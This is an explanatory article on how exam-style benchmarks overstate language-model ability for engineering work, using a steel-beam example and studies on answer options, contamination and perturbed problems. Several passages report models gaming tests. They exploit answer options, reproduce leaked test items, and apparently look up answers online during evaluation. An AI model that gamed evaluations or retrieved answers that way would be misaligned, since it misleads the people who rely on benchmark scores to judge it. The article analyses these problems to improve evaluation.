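# Why exam-derived benchmarks overstate language-model competence, and how engineering evaluations try to avoid it

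## What an exam score is taken to show, and what engineers do

A language model is a program that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Systems built on such models now answer questions, write software and operate other programs. The people who build, buy or regulate these systems compare them using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Many of the best-known benchmarks consist of exam questions, or of new questions in the same style. Engineers spend most of their working time on tasks that look rather different, such as finding out what a client needs, tracking down missing measurements and choosing between designs that would all more or less work. Judging how well a high score on the questions indicates fitness for this work requires both logic and measurement.

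### Items, answer keys and accuracy

Each question in a benchmark is an item. The makers record the correct answers in an answer key, and a grader compares the model's answers with the key. The score is usually accuracy, the number of items answered correctly divided by the number asked. The answer to one item in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions, is the number of paired tendons supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail. For its *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, the testing company Artificial Analysis takes one answer per question from each model. A second language model then judges whether that answer matches the key, with a small tolerance for numerical answers.

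Accuracy has a margin of error, like the result of an opinion poll. For *n* items and an accuracy of *p*, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), or about two percentage points for 2,500 items and an accuracy of 55%. So a nine-point lead on such a test is very unlikely to be luck. But the formula accounts only for chance in which questions the makers picked from a larger supply of similar ones, not for whether they were the right sort of question to ask.

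Exam questions became the usual benchmark material for practical reasons. Universities, publishers and professional bodies have written many of them, and experts have already agreed on the answers. For MMLU (Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding), for years the standard general test of language models, students collected multiple-choice questions from free online sources, including practice material for graduate-admission and medical licensing exams. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) attributes the popularity of multiple-choice and short-answer questions to their objectivity and the ease of scoring them automatically at scale. Automatic scoring is also much cheaper than paying a structural engineer to read and mark 2,500 design reports for each new model.

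An exam-derived benchmark is a set of test questions taken or adapted from exams, textbooks or similar sources, each with one answer that is easy to check.

### From a score to an ability

Psychologists who design tests use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. This depends on what the score is taken to show, so the same spelling test may measure spelling very well and writing poorly. The claim that a model answers 90% of undergraduate engineering questions correctly needs little support beyond the score, but the claim that it can do engineering needs much more.

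We make the larger claim about people all the time, often with good reason. Engineering licensure in the United States is a high-stakes example. The first exam is the Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam, which the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES) runs at computer testing centres. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's *FE Exam* page, it is a multiple-choice, knowledge-based exam of 110 questions in 5 hours and 20 minutes, or a little under three minutes per question. The University of Rhode Island's *Fundamentals of Engineering Exam* page gives six hours, including a tutorial and an optional break, and notes that candidates may use an official NCEES reference handbook. The exam therefore tests finding the right formula and applying it quickly more than remembering formulas.

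The FE exam, however, is only the second stage of engineering licensure, after an accredited degree, and has been since it was first given nationally in 1965 (Kaplan-Leiserson, *The Evolution of the FE*, 2015). Details vary by state, but the later stages typically include about four years of engineering experience, usually under licensed engineers, and the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam in the candidate's own discipline.

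A licensing board therefore knows a good deal about a candidate who passes the FE that the score doesn't measure. The candidate has finished a degree, which normally includes laboratory work and design projects. The candidate also has an ordinary human memory and a few years to study, so understanding the principles is by far the easiest way to prepare for 110 varied questions. People's abilities also tend to go together. Someone who can calculate the bending in a beam can nearly always read a drawing, notice an absurd number, and ask about a missing dimension. The FE can leave most of those abilities untested because few candidates lack them, and the years of supervised work give employers time to spot the exceptions.

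Hardly any of this carries over to a language model. Its training text may contain more textbooks and worked solutions than a person could read in a lifetime, and possibly the test questions themselves. It may reach a right answer by understanding the problem, recognising a familiar pattern, or a mixture of the two, and the score doesn't show which. It has no degree or apprenticeship to support the result. Most importantly, long experience shows that people who do well on exams tend to have the other skills too, but nobody can assume this of a system that learned so differently. A model with a high score may well have those skills, but someone has to test for them.

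When a person solves hard problems, we assume they can also solve easy ones. There is direct evidence that this assumption can fail for language models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 18 models with 544 prompts that people find straightforward, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts came in families of four closely related versions. On a single attempt, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly. When models had to succeed consistently across a whole family, the average for the same five fell to 85.8%, and the weaker models dropped much further.

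The researchers chose prompts partly for how surprising a failure would be, so these figures don't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which matters much more to an engineer reading drawings than to one writing a specification. Still, these models date from the same period as AI-assisted advances in research mathematics. For a human mathematician of that standard, miscounting mugs would be an occasional lapse, but for a model it is a repeatable weakness that a harder exam would not reveal.

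### The same beam as a question and as a job

A small problem makes the difference between exam and practice concrete. Here it is as an exam item:

*A simply supported steel beam spans 6 m and carries a uniform load of 10 kN/m, including its own weight. The allowable bending stress is 165 MPa. What is the smallest section modulus the beam can have?*

"Simply supported" means that the beam rests on a support at each end and is free to rotate there. The section modulus measures how well the shape of a cross-section resists bending. The largest bending moment occurs at mid-span and equals *wL*²/8, where *w* is the load per metre and *L* is the span. Here that is 10 × 6²/8 = 45 kN·m. Dividing by the allowable stress gives a required section modulus of about 273 cm³. A prepared candidate needs perhaps two minutes, and a machine can mark the answer instantly.

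An engineer's job might start with a couple who want to remove the wall between the kitchen and living room of their 1960s house. They want a flat ceiling with no visible beam, they have a budget, and there are no drawings. The engineer has to find out whether the wall carries any load, which may mean opening up the ceiling, and what is above it, such as a bedroom floor, part of the roof, or perhaps a bathroom that a previous owner added. The beam's span depends on where the new supports can go, which depends on foundations that nobody has looked at. The building code sets the minimum loads to design for and the limits to check against, and the local building department may have to approve the design.

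Suppose that after all this the engineer arrives at the numbers in the exam item, a 6 m span and 10 kN/m, and that a hidden beam can be at most 160 mm deep. A symmetrical beam of that depth with a section modulus of 273 cm³ has a second moment of area *I*, the property that governs stiffness, of about 2,180 cm⁴. Its sag at mid-span is 5*wL*⁴/(384*EI*), or 39 mm, where *E* is the stiffness of steel, about 200 GPa. A common limit in US building codes for floor members under full load is the span divided by 240, here 25 mm. The beam that earns full marks in the exam would be strong enough, but it would exceed this limit and the couple's ceiling would visibly sag.

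To meet the limit, the beam has to be about 55% stiffer. The engineer could specify a much heavier steel section of the same depth, if one exists and the builders can get it into the house. A deeper beam would be cheaper but would show below the ceiling. A post in the middle would also work, but it would stand where the couple had planned to put the table. A competent engineer could defend any of these, and the choice depends on money and taste as well as mechanics. This makes the job an open-ended task, which is one with many acceptable solutions and often with missing information or competing goals.

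By the time a candidate reads the exam version, its writer has already done most of the job:

- decided that the problem is about a beam, and that its ends are free to rotate;
- measured the span, and found and added up the loads;
- chosen the material and the stress it may safely carry;
- decided that bending strength is the thing to check, and left out sag, the supports and the foundations;
- removed the client, the budget and the building department;
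- guaranteed that the information is sufficient, that none of it is wrong, and that exactly one answer is correct.

An exam writer could add a second part about sag, but telling candidates to "check the deflection" would remove the difficulty, which was remembering to check.

The exam question is still useful, because an engineer who cannot calculate *wL*²/8, or recognise when a program has got it wrong, should not be removing walls. A low score is therefore fairly strong evidence that a person or model is not ready for the job, while a high score mostly rules out one reason for failure. The dispute over exam-derived benchmarks is largely about how many other reasons remain and how often they matter.

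### Where the exam-style tests stood in late 2026

MMLU no longer separates the best models. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) report in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that leading models score above 90% on it, and give this as a reason for building a harder benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* page now lists a harder version of MMLU under "legacy evaluations", along with GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and two mathematics tests.

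The harder replacement was Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the non-profit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in 2025. Nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees, wrote questions for a share of a $500,000 prize pool. The organisers tried every question on several leading models and rejected any that the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this filter, and expert reviewers reduced them to a public set of 2,500. The low initial scores were therefore partly a result of this design, as Phan and colleagues pointed out. An early score of 3% meant that the organisers had found questions the models of the day got wrong, but it was weak evidence of how far those models were from expert knowledge in general.

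The scores have since risen. In the consortium's own results, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7%, its later model o1 got 8.0%, and GPT-5, which came out after the questions were public, got 25.3%. The top score on Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard is now 54.8%, plus or minus about two points. In September 2026 the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a continually corrected edition of the test. It is meant for use once models reach the original's "noise ceiling", presumably the level at which models lose more of the remaining marks to faulty questions than to their own mistakes.

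Another refined edition, HLE-Diamond, has 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led on it with 68%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 64%. The step from 55% to 68% is not evidence of progress, because the question sets differ. Both models scored 78% on the reasoning half but 58% and 50%, respectively, on the knowledge half, so their main weakness was obscure facts. That probably matters less to an engineer than weak reasoning would, because an engineer can look facts up.

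The same results suggest that the HLE-Diamond ranking should not be read as a ranking of practical skill. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, scored only 37% on HLE-Diamond but came first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models carry out tasks through a computer's command line. But one model is weak evidence for a general rule, and GPT-6 Astra, which came second on HLE-Diamond, led a similar test of scientific work.

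"Humanity's Last Exam" (HLE) states that high accuracy would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended, verifiable questions, but "it would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence, a machine with the broad abilities of a person. The paper describes the questions as structured academic problems rather than open-ended research or creative problem-solving. Engineering makes up 4% of them, or about 100 questions. The submission rules prohibited open-ended questions, so a reviewer could have accepted a sufficiently difficult version of the beam calculation but would have had to reject the kitchen task.

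## How multiple-choice and short-answer grading raise scores

The beam question asked for a single number, about 273 cm³. Many exams would instead list options, such as 136, 273, 545 and 1,091 cm³, and ask for a letter. The physics is the same, but a candidate can now earn the mark without getting the calculation right. Asking for only the number prevents most of the ways to do this, but a correct number still earns full marks even if the reasoning behind it is bad.

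### Guessing and elimination

Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *p* of the questions, and picks at random among *k* options on the rest. Its expected score is

*p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*

If a model can answer 60% of the questions correctly and guesses at random among four options on the rest, its expected score is 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.70, so guessing adds ten points. Weaker models gain more. Expected scores rise from 20% to 40% for a weak model, but only from 90% to 92.5% for a strong one. More options reduce the gain, and with ten options the 60% model's expected score would be 64%.

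The usual correction for guessing inverts the formula, turning a score *s* into (*s* − 1/*k*)/(1 − 1/*k*), so 0.70 becomes 0.60 again. But it assumes that a model either knows the answer or has no idea, which ignores partial knowledge. Someone who has seen a few house beams might rule out 1,091 cm³ as far too large, leaving a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly. If our model could rule out two wrong options on every question it didn't know, it would score 80%, and the correction would estimate that it knew 73% of the answers rather than 60%.

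Ruling out absurd answers is an engineering skill, so a model deserves some of the extra points it gains by eliminating options on multiple-choice questions. But an engineer choosing a beam isn't given four options and a guarantee that one is right.

### Clues in the options

Multiple-choice options sometimes reveal the answer even without the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option with the question hidden. It scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. A language model wrote the extra wrong options for MMLU-Pro, and machine-written options seem easier to tell apart from the right answer.

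These clues are hard to remove. In TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the right answer was often the odd one out, so its makers released a version with only two options per question. The small model got 83% on that version, again without seeing the questions.

Such results show how much the options reveal about the answers, but not how many points a particular model gains from these clues. The small model had trained on other questions from the same tests, and without that training it scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A model that can read the question may also not need the clues. Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much in finding them either. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on options alone rose only slightly with more reasoning effort. Measuring how much the options raise a model's score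 requires testing it on the same questions with and without them.

### Working backwards from the options

Options also let a candidate check and repair an answer. If the question is an equation, the candidate can try each option. In the beam question, someone who mixes up the units and gets 27.3 cm³ will see 273 on the list and move the decimal point. Someone who misremembers the bending moment as *wL*²/10 will get 218 cm³, find it isn't on the list, and choose the nearest option, 273. Both get full marks. On a job, the first would specify a beam with a tenth of the required strength and the second a beam 20% too weak.

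In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) measured how much models gain from reasoning about the options. They tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and varied what the prompt included: only the options, the question with its options, only the question, or the question first and the options after the model had worked out an answer. They also tested replacing one option with "none of the above".

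Their measure of exploitation builds on the guessing formula. It takes the model's accuracy without options as *p*, works out the score that guessing would then produce, and subtracts this from the actual score with options:

*E* = *A*(options) − [*A*(free) + (1 − *A*(free))/*k*]

A positive *E* means that the options raised the score by more than guessing would. OpenAI's o3, for example, answered 77% of the questions correctly without options. Guessing among four options on the rest would bring it to 83%, so only points above that would count as exploitation.

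All the models with more than about 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning. For nearly all of them, guessing could not explain the gain. *E* was generally largest for reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Picking the option nearest to a wrong result, like the 218 cm³ above, explained only about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options but wrong without them. In the other cases, the model presumably tested the options or used them to find its own mistake.

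Multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to how well a model answered without options when it had to finish reasoning before it saw them and could then only name a letter. Most reasoning models can't be tested this way because they can't be stopped from reasoning again once the options appear. Making the wrong options more difficult didn't reliably fix the problem. With the questions hidden, reasoning models did better relative to chance on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, than ordinary models did on MMLU, which has four.

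I would not attribute the full 30 to 40 points to the options, though. The free answers were marked by a strict program that compared numbers and simplified algebra. If a model gave unnecessary decimal places and the last ones were off, it marked the answer wrong. Some of the gap probably comes from answers that a human marker would have accepted.

### Matching free answers to a reference

Chandak and colleagues propose a more forgiving way to mark free answers, which they call answer matching. The model receives only the question and writes its answer. A second model then receives the question, that answer and the reference answer, and checks whether the two answers mean the same thing, without having to solve the problem itself. Humanity's Last Exam already uses this method.

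To test it, the researchers needed to know which answers were correct. For competition mathematics, they could rely on a program that recognises equivalent expressions. They measured each method's agreement with that program using Scott's π, (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ), where *P*ₒ is the share of items on which two graders agree and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

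Multiple choice scored 0.26, and in 85% of its errors it gave credit for a question the model got wrong when it had to write its own answer. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a 1.7-billion-parameter matcher. A much larger model that judged the answers without a reference scored 0.72.

In another variant, the model received one option at a time and had to label it correct or incorrect. Overall accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching, but π was only 0.43. The variant therefore gave roughly the right average while often crediting the wrong questions. That might be good enough for a leaderboard, but not for finding out what a model can't do.

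For questions with answers in words, people graded the responses, and recent models used to match responses to reference answers agreed with them about as well as the people agreed with each other. The researchers first had to discard more than half of the questions, because many made sense only with their options or had several correct answers. On the remaining GPQA Diamond questions, removing the options lowered accuracy by more than 20% across the models, and the best model scored 60% without them. The ranking also changed, with several OpenAI models moving up and Meta's Llama 4 Scout dropping considerably.

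### Newer comparisons on the same questions

Similar gaps appear in newer models than the ones those two studies tested. The closest case to engineering is from atmospheric science. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models 670 calculation problems, both as multiple-choice questions with four options and as programming tasks, in which the model wrote a short program to compute the answer and the researchers ran it.

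They first found gaps of 20 to 39 points, after correcting for guessing and accepting any computed answer within 20% of the key. Then they checked the answer keys. The problems came from 67 templates, and 19 of these turned out to be faulty. A wrong key takes the mark away from a model that computes the right value, whereas a model that chooses from a list may still land on the option the key calls correct. For the three models that the team had run in both forms, the 480 problems with sound keys gave these results:

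| Model | With options | Corrected for guessing | Computed, within 20% | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.5% | 95.3% | 79.8% | 15.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 85.8% | 81.1% | 69.0% | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 90.0% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 26.7 |

About half of the original gap for Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore came from bad answer keys. The remaining gap is still large, and the need to write a program doesn't explain it, since capable models did about equally well in prose and in code on the team's own problems. Models often computed the same badly wrong value in both forms and, when they had options, chose the nearest one, which earned some of the points. In the clearest cases, the model noted that its value wasn't on the list. The format also matters when choosing a model, because DeepSeek-V4-flash beats GPT-5.5 with options but loses to it by nine points without them.

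Some tests give away less through their answer options. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) removed the options from GPQA Diamond questions and had a panel of five models mark the free answers. Average accuracy over 11 models fell from 66% to 51%. Guessing could account for 12 of those 15 points, because a model that knows 51% of the answers can expect to score 63% with four options. The remaining gap may be small because the makers of GPQA took explicit measures against clues in the options. The best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%, and guessing explains only about six of those 14 points.

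It is unclear whether stronger models gain more or less from answer options. Raman and colleagues found larger gaps for larger models. But on questions about the news, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that multiple choice overstated accuracy by about 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. Under the guessing formula alone, the weaker model would gain more.

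A comparison from August 2026 looks at single questions instead of averages. For *LongAudioSpan*, Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about recordings between ten minutes and more than two hours long, and posed each one both with four options and as an open question. Model judges scored the open answers against a rubric, a list of criteria with points. An open answer passed if it earned at least 80% of the points and failed if it earned 20% or less. For five commercial models, the pairs of one question and one model divided as follows:

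- 21% passed in both forms;
- 15% failed in both;
- 19% were right only in multiple choice;
- 6% were right only as an open answer;
- about 39% had an open answer between the two limits, which counted as neither a pass nor a fail.

Success only with options occurred in 19% of all pairs, and success only without them in 6%. Among pairs with a clear result, the shares were about 31% and 10%. Either way, success only with options was about three times as common.

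One question was when the first customer in a recording began to speak. All five models picked 08:12 from the list, but none gave that time when they had to answer without options. Two quoted the customer's opening sentence but gave the wrong time for it. The models could recognise the answer here but not produce it. The overall figures are harder to interpret because the rubric often required supporting details and times that the multiple-choice question didn't, so some of the 19% may reflect these extra requirements.

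### How options mislead a model that knows the answer

The 6% who did better without options may have been misled by the wrong ones. A well-written wrong option is meant to be attractive, so it can draw in a candidate who would never have thought of it unprompted. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, all five models summarised a recording correctly in their own words, but four of them then chose a more dramatic wrong option over the same summary.

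Multiple-choice grading can also penalize engineers for considering something the question writer left out. An engineer with the kitchen ceiling in mind would notice that the beam sags too much, work out that a beam of the same depth needs a section modulus of about 420 cm³, and choose 545, but the correct answer in the key is 273. Answer matching would also mark 420 wrong, but a person reading the working would see at once why the answer differed from the key.

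Reasoning models may also choose an option because they suspect a trick. When Raman and colleagues hid the question and included "none of the above" among the options, the models chose it 56% of the time, although it was correct only 25% of the time. In their written reasoning, they often treated the item as a trick question.

Other errors come from how the options are laid out. In *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on questions about images and laid out the same options in 48 ways, with capital or small letters, dots or brackets, line breaks or commas. On one set of questions, a change of layout moved the model LLaVA-OV from second-last place to first and changed its accuracy by nearly 50 points. Part of the cause is that models read text in chunks called tokens. Some models read "(A" as a single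 token, so the separate token "A" that they have to give as their answer never appears in the question.

Newer models' scores still change with layout, though less than older models' scores do. GPT-5.2 mini's accuracy on one of the image tests ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% across the 48 layouts, which is enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores.

### Right answers with wrong working

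Even without options to choose from, only the final answer is graded. A candidate might treat the beam's whole load of 60 kN as if it were at mid-span, get a bending moment of 60 × 6/4 = 90 kN·m, and then halve it "because two supports share the load". The result, 45 kN·m, is correct, and so is the section modulus calculated from it, even though the reasoning is nonsense. If the beam instead carries two loads of 30 kN, one a third of the way in from each end, the same method gives 45 kN·m again, but the correct value is 60 kN·m.

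Mathematics offers the best evidence on how often models reach right answers through faulty reasoning, because a proof consists entirely of working. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) graded both the final answers and the steps of models' solutions to inequality problems. The most common fault was a gap in the logic, with an average failure rate of 85% across the models. Generalising from a few easy cases was second, at 60%. Larger models found the right final answer steadily more often, but this trend largely disappeared when the steps also had to be valid.

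Tools can widen the gap between a model's final-answer score and the quality of its reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) compared seven models with and without external tools, and found that the tools raised final-answer accuracy while the mathematical reasoning got weaker on average. Part of that evidence comes from models that grade individual steps, and these graders are less reliable on the long solutions of stronger models.

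The best-known study of full solutions is *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), which tested models on the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. The models had to prove their results in full, and human judges graded the proofs. Leading models at the time did very well in competitions that required only a numerical answer, but on the olympiad proofs the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned about a quarter of the points, and the others earned less than 5%.

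These scores are out of date as a measure of what AI can prove, because AI systems have since helped to prove new results in research mathematics. But they still illustrate the problem with grading only final answers. A final-answer test could not have revealed how weak the proofs were in early 2025, or how much they later improved. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found a related gap in newer models, which were good at guessing whether a proof was correct but much worse when they had to justify the verdict. The gap was smaller for the best models, so a right answer from a strong model is probably better evidence of sound reasoning than it was in 2025.

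### Cheap, repeatable and free of judges

Defenders of multiple-choice and short-answer grading can point out that it is cheap and consistent and needs no judge. They can also argue that a test doesn't have to measure practical skill directly if its scores correlate with that skill, but whether they do is a separate question.

Cost is a strong reason not to use full solutions. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) says that checking proofs written in ordinary language still relies mainly on experts, which is expensive at scale. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify each step of a proof written in its formal language, but few engineering answers come in that form. The cost argument mostly fails for free short answers. Chandak and colleagues compared the total cost of testing 17 models and found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice.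 Models wrote longer responses when they had options, often solving the problem first and then going through the list if their result wasn't on it, and the extra text cost more than the matcher.

Multiple-choice marking is repeatable, but models' answers are less so. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Iranian Doctoral Entrance Exams* (2026) tested four models on 433 electrical and computer engineering questions in both Persian and English. Each model chose the same option in both languages for only 75% to 83% of the questions. Overall accuracy still did not differ significantly between the languages, because the changes mostly cancelled out. A multiple-choice score can therefore be quite stable even when the individual answers are not. This matters little for ranking models, but a lot to someone relying on a model for a particular calculation.

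The best argument for multiple-choice grading is that it needs no judge. Model judges make errors, and Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher with a vague answer or with several answers at once. They suggest also reporting multiple-choice results, so that a model that scores well only under the matcher looks suspicious.

For numerical questions, however, a test can do without both answer options and judges. Ran and colleagues' own benchmark has 436 textbook problems with carefully checked keys, and a program accepts any computed answer within 5% of the reference. GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% on it. The best models evidently don't need answer options to solve well-posed textbook problems, and there is little reason to include them for a calculation like the beam's.

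## What changes when an exam problem is reworded or left open

Changing the beam question, unlike removing its answer options, shows at least in part whether a model worked out the answer of 273 cm³ or saw it with the question during training. A more drastic change is to leave out decisions the exam writer made in advance, such as which quantity to check, and see whether the model can make them.

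### Questions the model has met before

Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies, in a model's training data. It happens easily because developers train models on text from the public internet, where most benchmarks are also published. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes it from a milder problem, in which a model has trained on a benchmark's practice questions but not on the test itself. Students do something similar when they work through past papers, and few people would call that cheating. But while a model that has seen three school arithmetic problems may have to reason about the fourth, one that has seen 10,000 may need little more than a familiar method to solve the next.

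Training on the test itself is worse, and it still happens. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four base models, which have not yet had the extra training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model received a few solved examples and a test question, and could keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base went on to write further questions from the same test in the right order, with their answers and, in one case, the original's spelling mistake. None of this was in its prompt. It reproduced 80% of the test questions in GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school arithmetic problems, and 35% of those in the main GPQA set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced less than 1% of GSM8K and none of GPQA.

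The researchers then marked every reproduced question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85% to 69%, moving it from first place to last among the four. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because a model that can recite a question may also be able to solve it. ERNIE's score on GSM8K alone fell from 91% to 17%, but this does not show that the model can do only 17% of grade-school arithmetic.

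Models with web access can also look up the answers during a test. In *Do LLMs cheat on benchmarks*, Reiter cites a study in which some models' scores fell by 15% after the researchers blocked a website hosting some of the test data.

### New questions of the same difficulty

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, but they can write new questions and see whether the score drops. A lower score may only mean that the new questions are harder. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) took unusual care to avoid this problem when they made GSM1k, 1,205 problems in the style of GSM8K. People wrote all of them without help from a language model, and the researchers matched the two sets in number of steps and size of answer. When shown four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 22%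 of the time, against 20% by guessing. Under a time limit, people solved slightly more of the new problems than of the old.

Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new set, and Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on it at almost every size. The leading models of the time lost little or nothing. Even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems, so its old score was too high but partly reflected real ability.

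A perturbed variant, which is a test problem with new numbers or wording but the same structure, takes less work to make. If the beam spans 7 m and carries 12 kN/m, the required section modulus is 445 cm³, and a memorised answer of 273 cm³ is wrong. For school arithmetic, such changes now make little difference to a good model. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested this on 1,000 problems, and Claude Haiku 4.5's score fell by 1.3 points when it reasoned in ordinary text.

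*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that small changes to the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks lowered DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score by 13 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro's by 16. The changed tasks may have been somewhat harder, which would explain part of the drop. But there are also signs that Kimi had been exposed to some test material. One task on a different benchmark was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, Kimi gave the exact vocal ranges that the hidden tests checked, although the task never mentioned them.

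### A drone at three levels of difficulty

New numbers turn the beam question into another beam question. They don't turn it into the kitchen job, and to compare the two kinds of work one has to give both to the same models. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EngiBench*, did this with 16 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. Zhou and colleagues published the final version in July 2026, in the Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They illustrate its three levels with a drone:

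- **Level 1** needs one formula. A drone runs at 200 W for 30 minutes, and the question is how much energy it uses. The answer is 200 × 1,800 = 360,000 joules.
- **Level 2** needs several steps. A drone has to fly 6 km at 30 km/h. It needs 180 W on the flat second half and 20% more on the uphill first half. Can an 8,000 mAh, 11.1 V battery support the trip? Each half takes six minutes, so the flight uses 21.6 + 18 = 39.6 watt-hours. The battery holds 88.8, which is plenty.
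- **Level 3** is open-ended. The task is to design a drone system for deliveries in a city, balancing range, payload and cost, and to justify the design.

Someone planning real deliveries would also want to know about wind, ageing batteries and the return flight. The question writer has decided that these don't matter at Level 2, but at Level 3 the model has to raise them itself.

Levels 1 and 2 contain about 1,700 problems. The researchers took them from public benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, and from university assignments, exams and teaching material, keeping only those with some connection to engineering. Level 3 has 43 problems from mathematical modelling competitions held between 2010 and 2024. They started with nearly 1,000 and kept those that had an official marking scheme and didn't depend on complicated diagrams or large tables.

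### Three ways to rewrite a problem

The researchers also rewrote each Level 1 and Level 2 problem in three ways to find out why a model failed. The perturbed variant changes the numbers, the wording or both. The knowledge-enhanced variant adds the formulas, constants and unit conversions. For the beam, it would add *wL*²/8 and the rule for dividing by the allowable stress. The mathematics-only variant removes the engineering. In one of the researchers' examples, the original problem asks for the length of a floating platform that is 2 m wide and sinks 1 cm under a load of 60 kg. The mathematics-only variant defines *x* as 60/(2 × 0.01 × 1,000) and asks for its value.

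If a model does worse on the perturbed variant than on the original, its original score may have depended on familiar wording or numbers. If it does better when the problem includes the formulas, it either couldn't produce them or didn't apply them unprompted. A further improvement on the mathematics-only variant suggests difficulty interpreting the situation and setting up the calculation. Any remaining errors come from the calculation itself or from a faulty answer key.

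Average accuracy, and the results for one small model, were as follows:

| Version | Level 1, all models | Level 2, all models | Level 2, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.9% | 66.6% | 48.7% |
| Perturbed | 81.5% | 61.6% | 37.3% |
| Knowledge-enhanced | 85.5% | 68.6% | 53.9% |
| Mathematics only | 89.4% | 79.2% | 69.4% |

On Level 2, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B lost 11.4 points on the perturbed variant, then gained 16.6 from the added knowledge and another 15.5 when only the mathematics was left. Contamination is a plausible reason for the initial loss. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that Qwen2.5 models were susceptible to contamination on widely used tests such as MATH-500, and Zhou and colleagues took some of their problems from MATH, the larger collection from which MATH-500 is drawn. Scores for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models in the study, barely moved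 with any of the changes. The model lost 1.2 points on the perturbed variant and gained only 2.4 from the added knowledge.

However, contamination may not explain all of the loss on perturbed problems. A language model rewrote the problems, and its instructions included making the answer "as difficult as possible". Some of the average five-point loss on Level 2 may therefore come from harder problems, a possibility Zhang and colleagues had worked to rule out.

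Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models struggle mainly with structuring the problem rather than with computation, but their averages support a weaker claim. The models got 38.4% of the perturbed Level 2 problems wrong. The added knowledge reduced this by 7 percentage points, and having the calculation set up for them reduced it by another 10.6. The models still got about 21% of the problems wrong, so more than half of the original errors remained. Some of these may be due to faulty problems rather than the models' arithmetic. People checked the rewritten problems, but Ran and colleagues' experience with their answer keys shows how easily such faults survive.

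Adding formulas to the problems helped most in chemical and biological engineering, where many problems depend on knowing the right formula. It helped little in systems and control, the models' weakest field, where the problems involve longer chains of reasoning.

### Problems without an answer key

The Level 3 problems are all labelled "open-ended", but some are more open than others. In one, the task is to find a breeding schedule that keeps expected loss low on a sheep farm where conception, length of pregnancy and litter size all vary by chance. Each empty pen adds one unit of loss a day, and each missing pen adds three. Another problem is close to an exam question. Eight people in a team exercise hold up a drum by ropes, and the task is to calculate the drum's tilt after 0.1 seconds, given how hard and when each person pulls.

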